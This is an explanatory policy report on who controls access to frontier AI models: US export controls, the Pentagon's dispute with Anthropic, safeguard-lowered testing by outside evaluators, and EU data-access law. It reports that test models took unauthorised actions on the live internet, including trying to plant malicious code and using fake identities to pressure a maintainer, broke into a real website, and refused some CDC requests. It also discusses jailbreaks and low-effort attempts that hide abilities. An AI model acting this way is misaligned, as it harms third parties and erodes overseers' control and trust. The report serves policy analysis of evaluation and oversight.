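The June order made no distinction between foreign countries, so it treated the security chief of a British hospital the same as a Russian intelligence officer. It would not have blocked an American ransomware gang. R Street observes that it also could not stop an American from passing answers to a foreign friend. Rozenshtein points out that the order covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the weakness that worried the government.

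By 26 June Lutnick had largely stopped using nationality to decide which individuals could have access. Access now depended on a person's employer, as it does in the higher tiers of the companies' own programmes. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for organisations that the government had approved, all of them American. Their foreign employees could use the model, but Americans who worked elsewhere could not, even though the export rules had never applied to Americans.

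### Allies with no say

Foreign governments learned that Anthropic could keep a promise of access only if Washington allowed it. The European Commission warned that US export controls "should not be discriminatory" against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, added that Europe was "not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). Britain lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that it had "zero chance" (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

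The EU then opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could no longer decide the matter, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). European countries can pass laws that bind an American company when it sells in Europe. They cannot bind the US Commerce Department this way, and their citizens do not vote for the president who appoints its head. Control over access for users abroad had passed from a company that wanted their business to a government that had no obligation to them.

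*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) recounts how politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for Europe to build its own AI. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do, and makes it harder to respond together if an attack hits several countries at once.

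Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the US government on their behalf. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

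## The Pentagon's demand for Claude without Anthropic's limits

Less than four months before the US government restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models, it was demanding wider use of Claude for itself. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not permit two uses, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal business. The Pentagon said it was entitled to an exception and that Anthropic had no right to refuse, whereas security firms and laboratories that want fewer safeguards have to persuade the company to grant one.

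### Two forbidden uses and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts this history mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms to let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In a later appeals ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit says such warfare could involve Claude identifying a target, determining that the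 conditions for an attack are met and launching the strike.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but not those two.

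Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded drafts with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called his concerns "understandable" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin pointed out that the two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger and essential to national security.

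Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

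### Contract terms, usage policies and trained refusals

Reports such as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* tend to describe the dispute as one about "guardrails". The Pentagon's demand concerned a promise in a contract, though the word could also refer to a refusal trained into the model.

On Anthropic's public models, classifiers back up the trained refusals. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor that couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the risk scores it recorded. Once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic couldn't change it, switch it off or read what users typed.

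A usage policy binds customers only because they accept it by contract. The contractors whose platforms the Pentagon used had accepted a special version of Anthropic's policy. Lin found that this was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, that would have broken the terms, but Anthropic would probably never have known.

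The "all lawful uses" clause was a contract term that would have replaced the usage policy. Signing it would have changed what the Pentagon was allowed to do with Claude, but not the model itself. The Pentagon already had a version with reduced safeguards but lacked permission to use it for two purposes. According to NTD, the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either.

Safeguards inside the model became important later, when the government had to justify the designation. In a memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it lacked the access to do this, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might secretly train a future version to follow its own moral and political judgments. They also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the CDC,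 which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the CDC suspected malice.

The worry about future versions is partly reasonable. A contract that allows all lawful uses does little good if the model refuses the work, and Anthropic openly trains Claude to weigh helpfulness against harm. The department tests each new model before using it, but testers can miss things. However, the same worry applies to any company that trains a model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The worry also implies that signing the clause would not have removed the risk. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic would still have faced the government's measures if it had accepted the department's terms.

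### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

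The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this as covering covert attacks and did not think a supplier became an adversary by arguing openly about a contract. The law before the D.C. Circuit, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the government more latitude because it covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use.

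Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had stopped the model from doing work government users requested. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas, which left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The court therefore relied partly on Claude's trained refusals to uphold the exclusion of a company that had refused a contract term. This part of the reasoning is weak if the refusals came from the commercial model, as they did at the CDC, but stronger as a general point about buying a product whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's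 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. In his memo, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Katsas instead concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a term that the department considered essential.

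Lin's explanation fits the broadest measures better. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Katsas's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion, which kept Claude out of the department's supply chain, because a buyer that can't get the terms it wants will normally go elsewhere, regardless of what the seller has said in interviews.

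Anthropic could contest that exclusion only after it took effect, and only with the department that had imposed it. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. Katsas considered this opportunity enough to satisfy due process. Lin held that, without an emergency, the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting under the other law.

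By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling rejected the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, as well as the orders under which most of the agencies in the case had dropped Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the court's ruling exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to hear it.

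### The argument for the department

The department holds that officials who answer to the public should decide whether to go ahead with a lawful use. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" determining what the armed forces could do. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses when the military depends on it, because commanders then can't be sure what they will be able to do.

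As a practical example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility. But a commander under attack should not have to wait for a software company to answer a call, and Michael understandably heard the offer as Anthropic claiming a right to approve military operations.

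### The argument for Anthropic

Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but it claimed the right to decline to supply Claude for certain work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic Sues Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the company said it had never tested Claude for either of the banned uses and was not confident that it would work safely in lethal autonomous warfare. A supplier can refuse to approve its product for an untested use without challenging the customer's authority. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so a good test result might not have changed its mind.

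On surveillance, Amodei told Michael that AI had changed what was possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address". An agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about Americans. Officials could never have read them all, so legislators had little reason to forbid combining them into a profile of every citizen. A model could do that work cheaply, and a clause allowing all lawful uses would permit any use Congress had not yet thought to ban.

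This is a strong argument for Congress to update the law, but a weaker one for Anthropic to set the rule in the meantime, since nobody elected Anthropic either. Still, refusing to take part in something is different from forbidding it. The department could still buy another company's model, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If Claude had been the only model capable of the work, Anthropic's refusal would have been much closer to the veto that Hegseth complained about.

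### Whether the state is entitled to an unlocked model

Hegseth wrote that the department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". An elected government has a far better claim than a supplier to decide how its soldiers use their equipment, but it needs a law such as the Defense Production Act to make a company produce that equipment or sell it on the government's terms. Hegseth threatened to use the act but designated Anthropic instead, so the courts in these cases did not have to decide whether the act can force a developer to supply a model without its limits. If the limits were trained into the model, such an order would also require the company to build a different one.

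The government can still make unrestricted use a condition of buying a model, and both courts accepted that it may choose its suppliers. The danger is that it can make refusal ruinous, and a company that expects to lose most of its business by refusing has little real choice. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling had also left other contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk.

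Hegseth was in effect making the legitimacy objection on behalf of the state, arguing that a company with no mandate was restricting what the public's representatives could do. The objection usually concerns limits on what users can do for themselves, such as one that stops a security tester from examining her own client's network. But Anthropic's two limits mainly protected people other than the user. Lifting them would have given the Pentagon more freedom, possibly at the expense of Americans whose records it searched and people its weapons struck. American voters have some control over the Pentagon, but they can't easily object to surveillance they don't know about, and foreigners in a war zone have no vote.

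### What vetting could have settled

Anthropic knew who the Pentagon was and had already given it looser terms than the public. The government had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Neither check could settle whether the two uses were acceptable or who should decide.

Approving uses case by case might have helped if someone other than Anthropic had done it. A special federal court already approves some intelligence surveillance in secret, and Congress could send hard cases involving AI to a similar body. The department would probably not have accepted such a reviewer voluntarily, because it objected to any outside limit on lawful uses. Congress would have to require the review by law, and in doing so would itself decide which uses of AI are lawful.

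Testing is a more promising way to narrow the disagreement over weapons. Before the department used Claude in a strike, the two sides could have agreed on how reliably it must identify targets and what human supervision it would need. That would have addressed Anthropic's doubts about whether Claude was ready, but not any objection Anthropic had to autonomous killing even by a machine that worked perfectly.

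## Evaluators who test models with safeguards lowered

Outside evaluators need models with fewer safeguards so they can find out how dangerous a model is and tell the developer, a government or the public. Government institutes and a few private organisations do this work, often before a model's release. Their findings can lead a developer to change the safeguards for everyone. But the developer usually decides who may test its model and on what terms.

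### Why a refusal spoils the test

If a model refuses an evaluator's request to break into a simulated network, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have done it. Anyone who later finds a jailbreak will be able to use whatever ability the refusal hid. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls it a false negative when a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

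A developer can avoid the problem by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, and by letting evaluators switch off the classifiers. Evaluators can then measure how much protection the safeguards add by comparing results with and without them. Reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, can also help them distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from real inability.

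Evaluators also test the safeguards themselves by leaving them on and trying to get past them. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers for this purpose, along with details of known weaknesses.

### What the government institutes get

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that it later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take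 part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes any resulting improvements as voluntary.

NIST did not say in that announcement whether CAISI may publish a result that a developer dislikes. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and members of Congress were asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The centre now has a new name, no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

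Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the defence think tank RUSI. Developers let AISI switch off their classifiers, and AISI publishes findings about named models. For example, it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

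Britain's AISI depends on American companies being willing to share their models, and on the US government not discouraging them. The Trump administration asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, then dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The European Commission, by contrast, can legally demand access.

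Evaluators also get little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues explain that in a week or so, evaluators mostly reuse existing tests and find obvious problems. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that fail. However, longer testing can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluators could assess a different version from the one the public gets.

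### Private evaluators and their contracts

Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, METR measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Their access depends on what each developer agrees to, and Hurel and colleagues found that such decisions "remain ad hoc". Private evaluators must also negotiate whether they may publish, and developers usually protect themselves with measures such as non-disclosure agreements.

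Developers also choose how much to reveal about their own testing. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that nothing in its internal results contradicted METR's findings. That is better than saying nothing, but METR could have learned more from seeing the results.

### Proposals for standard terms

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that developers, evaluators and regulators can say precisely what they mean.

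| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Send requests to it, including a helpful-only version; switch classifiers off; read the chain of thought | Also fine-tune it and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also inspect and alter its internal activity; test the classifiers separately |
| Information from the developer | Hidden instructions, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work | Also detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
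| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | The largest jumps, or releases that depend on the test results |

This scheme includes lowered safeguards at its lowest level of access, so outside evaluators would get them even for a minor update. The higher levels mainly make results more reliable. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sends 200 requests will probably miss it, but one who can see the model's output probabilities may be able to estimate the risk directly. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 now. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the deep access of Level 3 on a closed model.

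The Access–Risk Matrix in RUSI's report rates how much each kind of access, such as sending requests to a model, reading its internals or changing them, contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. Permission to change the internals is rated the most dangerous, because someone could remove safety features or plant a hidden flaw. Permission only to send requests is among the safest overall, but it still carries a high risk of jailbreaks and a medium risk of theft, since an evaluator could train a copy of the model on its answers.

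Hurel and colleagues match the risks with controls, including accounts that expire automatically, security assessments of evaluators, and a deadline, measured in hours, for telling the developer about a dangerous discovery. They based the ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and describe them as indicative. Google supported the project, which may affect how much weight readers give the developers' worries. The matrix covers only risks that people cause through malice or carelessness, not risks from models that misbehave on their own.

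Independent researchers who have no contract often study public models by trying to defeat the safeguards, which can get their accounts closed or expose them to a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. RUSI's controls include a similar clause, but as a contract term it would protect only evaluators whom the developer had already accepted. A safe harbour written into law could protect researchers whom the company would rather keep out. They would still have to defeat the safeguards themselves, because protection from punishment doesn't give them a helpful-only model.

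### The developer picks its examiner

ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. A safety agency can buy the same car as everyone else, but an evaluator who pays for the public AI model gets one that still refuses some requests. Only the developer can supply the version with lowered safeguards, which most needs testing, so the developer controls who tests it, for how long and what they may reveal.

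An evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is judging, because it could lose access to the next model after a harsh report. Evaluators may well resist this pressure, but when a developer announces that outsiders found nothing alarming, the public can't easily tell whether the model was safe or the test was too gentle. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the tested version available so that others can repeat the work. An independent mediator, like the one Harrington and Vermeulen proposed for research access, could also choose the evaluators.

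US policy still leaves most of this testing to the companies. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but more than a month later it had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, have urged the administration to make federal standards and independent testing mandatory (CyberScoop, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). Even under a mandate, a developer could choose a friendly evaluator unless the law gave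 that choice to someone else.

### Security and cost

Developers worry that each additional evaluator creates another way for a model or its secrets to leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. An evaluator who works for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even with honest evaluators, staff have to spend time setting up and supervising access.

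Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can work through the developer's servers, use temporary accounts and read confidential documents on site. These precautions protect well against theft because an evaluator who only sends requests to a hosted model never holds the weights, unlike Meta's researchers. Cost is a weak excuse for a large company about to offer a model to millions of people, though a small developer might struggle to spare the staff. None of these precautions addresses what a model might do while an honest evaluator is testing it.

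### The tests that reached real targets

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the models connected to the internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

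AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It also had not given the models instructions on how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits. These faults don't fully explain the behaviour, because the models also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

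Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. One of its fictional targets happened to share a name with a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed both incidents on 4 August and announced a review of its outside testing. It would reconsider how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, when a test must stop and how quickly evaluators must report problems. AISI had taken six days to tell OpenAI. OpenAI also promised to meet other laboratories and evaluators, but announced no new rules.

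AISI was more specific about its own changes. It will require a justification for internet access, restrict which connections a model can make, monitor tests in real time and check that each task has a solution. It also plans an outside review by METR.

### Giving more people the same access

AISI and Irregular would have passed any reasonable check of identity, credentials or purpose. Their failures were in how they contained and monitored the models, so an access programme needs to check applicants' technical controls as well as the applicants themselves. Anthropic already requires limits on outbound network traffic for Red Team Access, though not for its lowest tier.

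AISI stressed that the exact configurations it tested were not on sale and that it had no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. A difficult hacking challenge probably pushes a model harder than most customers' work does. But vetted customers already had Mythos 5 with reduced cyber safeguards. Six days after disclosing the incidents, OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue, which is open to individuals such as freelancers, who have no security team to notice strange traffic.

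The incidents are a poor argument for keeping all testing inside the companies, since the Hugging Face break-in came from OpenAI's own testing. Developers could instead require evaluators to work in an environment that the developer builds and monitors. This would contain accidents better, but it would let the developer see which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for. A shared test facility under independent control would avoid that problem, and small evaluators could use it without building their own. The facility would need funding, and CAISI's $10 million a year would cover little of the cost.

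## European law: a regulator vets the researcher

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 European Union law, national regulators now decide which researchers can see the largest online platforms' internal data. Researchers apply to a regulator, and if it approves them, the platform must provide the data. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own evaluators.

Article 40 covers platform data, not AI models, and gives no one a right to a model with reduced safeguards. It is still the best test so far of having a regulator vet researchers instead of the company that holds what they want to study. A second law, the AI Act, lets the European Commission demand access to a model, but only for its own staff and experts it appoints.

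### What researchers can ask for

The duty applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. There are about 25 of them, including social networks, shopping sites and pornography sites.

The European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025) describes two routes to data. Researchers ask the company for data that anyone can see on its site. For data that only the company can see, they apply to a regulator and have to meet more conditions.

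The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the second route. Researchers can ask what individual users saw, how a platform personalises its recommendations, what it learned from testing new features on users, and how its moderation systems work. The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or interference in elections, or judge what the platform does about them.

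Each platform must publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers can also request data that is not listed. Otherwise, a company could avoid awkward questions by keeping its catalogue short, since outsiders rarely know what it records.

### An application, step by step

Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation, for example with an employment contract. They declare that they have no commercial interest in the project, disclose who is paying for it and promise to publish the results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data, for how long, and how they will keep it secure.

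Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform is established, but only the platform's regulator can decide. The researcher's own regulator just gives a first assessment. Much of the work therefore falls to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

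The regulator has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide, and can take longer if it explains the delay. It must give reasons if it refuses. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which is in effect an order that sets the dates when access begins and ends.

The regulator also sets the terms of access. For sensitive data, it can require researchers to work in a secure computing environment that logs everything they open. A third party may run this environment. The platform can't add its own limits on standard analysis software or on how long researchers keep the data. A summary of every request goes on a public website.

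The platform may ask the regulator to change a request only if it doesn't have the data, or if providing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. Commercial harm does not automatically justify a refusal, though it can justify stricter security. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (Van de Kerkhof, 2025) warns that a platform's objections are hard to verify. A regulator can ask independent experts for help, but the platform will usually know its own systems better than they do.

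A platform that disagrees with the regulator's decision has five working days to propose mediation. The regulator may decline. If it agrees, the platform pays for an impartial mediator, and the two sides have up to 40 working days to settle. If they fail, the regulator's decision stands. *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole process at a maximum of 175 working days, or about eight months, not counting extensions or lawsuits. Platforms can challenge a request in court, as the Irish law firm Matheson explains in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

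Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, in the Law Reform Commission's revised text, gives researchers 14 days to request a review if the regulator rejects their application or proposes to end their access. The Daybreak users who lost access without warning in August had no comparable protection.

### Almost a year without an approval

The application website opened on 28 October 2025, and Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied the same day. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on hidden political advertising around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three researchers had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work. The Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026.

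Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that they failed five of the seven criteria. They had not justified the data they wanted, shown that they could keep it secure, or said enough about their independence and about what they would publish. They had also not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose opinion turned out not to be binding.

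The two researchers mostly blame themselves. They wrote the application like a research grant proposal, but it was a legal filing that needed their universities' lawyers, security staff and data protection officers. They also think strict requirements are right for such sensitive data. But they had helped to test the system and still misjudged it badly, so a small institute with no legal department has little chance of succeeding.

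Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said around the same time that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

In September, regulators had still approved none of the applications for non-public data, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Applicants typically go through several rounds of questions, must meet international security standards and must apply separately for each platform.

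One report conflicts with Weller's account. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. But the group's own page, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, describes only a request for data, so Weller is probably right.

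Some of the delay comes from the procedure being new. The Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants in February, too late for the first applications. Even so, after more than ten months, no researcher had received access under the law.

### What happened when a platform did the vetting

Under Article 40's other route, for public data, researchers apply to the platform. The Commission fined X €40 million over how the company treated these researchers, which suggests that companies should not be the ones to vet researchers, even though they can decide quickly.

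According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, X read the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly, gave researchers too little data and banned them from scraping it (copying web pages automatically). The Commission drew on exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that platforms may not use high prices to keep researchers out or reject them because of their location.

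X had an obvious reason to be strict, because the researchers might have found something embarrassing. A regulator has less to fear from the results, but it may be too cautious because it gains little from approving people and could face a lawsuit or a scandal over a leak. Both routes have disappointed researchers, but when X controlled access, a public authority could investigate and fine it.

### ChatGPT comes under Article 40

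On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot to get such a label (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). From January 2027, researchers will be able to ask for OpenAI's data under Article 40. The Irish regulator will help supervise the service, according to Goel (2026, *European Commission brings ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under Digital Services Act rules*).

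The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear how far the law applies to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, though they think OpenAI may have to assess risks from those too.

A researcher could plausibly ask for records of the searches that ChatGPT declines to answer, if she can link them to a risk such as harm to public debate before an election. The records would be useful evidence in the dispute over safeguards, but they would not give her access to a version of ChatGPT that answers those searches.

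### The Commission's power to demand a model

The AI Act goes further by letting the Commission itself evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to enforce this power since August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission normally starts by requesting information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law, it can evaluate the model directly. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a Europe-wide risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of outside experts.

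The company must then provide access or face a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, who may come from the scientific panel. The Commission's rules for the panel aim to keep its members independent of every AI provider. So the developer doesn't choose its examiner, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States.

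Article 92 does not mention reduced-safeguard versions. "Other technical means" could cover much more than the interface that customers use, and the Commission evidently wanted it to. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft of the detailed rules listed the model's weights, the computers that host it, and access to "inspect and modify". With that access, the Commission's experts could themselves switch off the classifiers and train the model to stop refusing.

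It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer hand over a helpful-only version that it already keeps for internal tests. The developer might argue that this is a different model from the one it sells. The Commission could reply that the sold model's refusals would spoil the test. The Commission has the better argument, since the power exists to find out how risky a model is, but a court might have to settle it.

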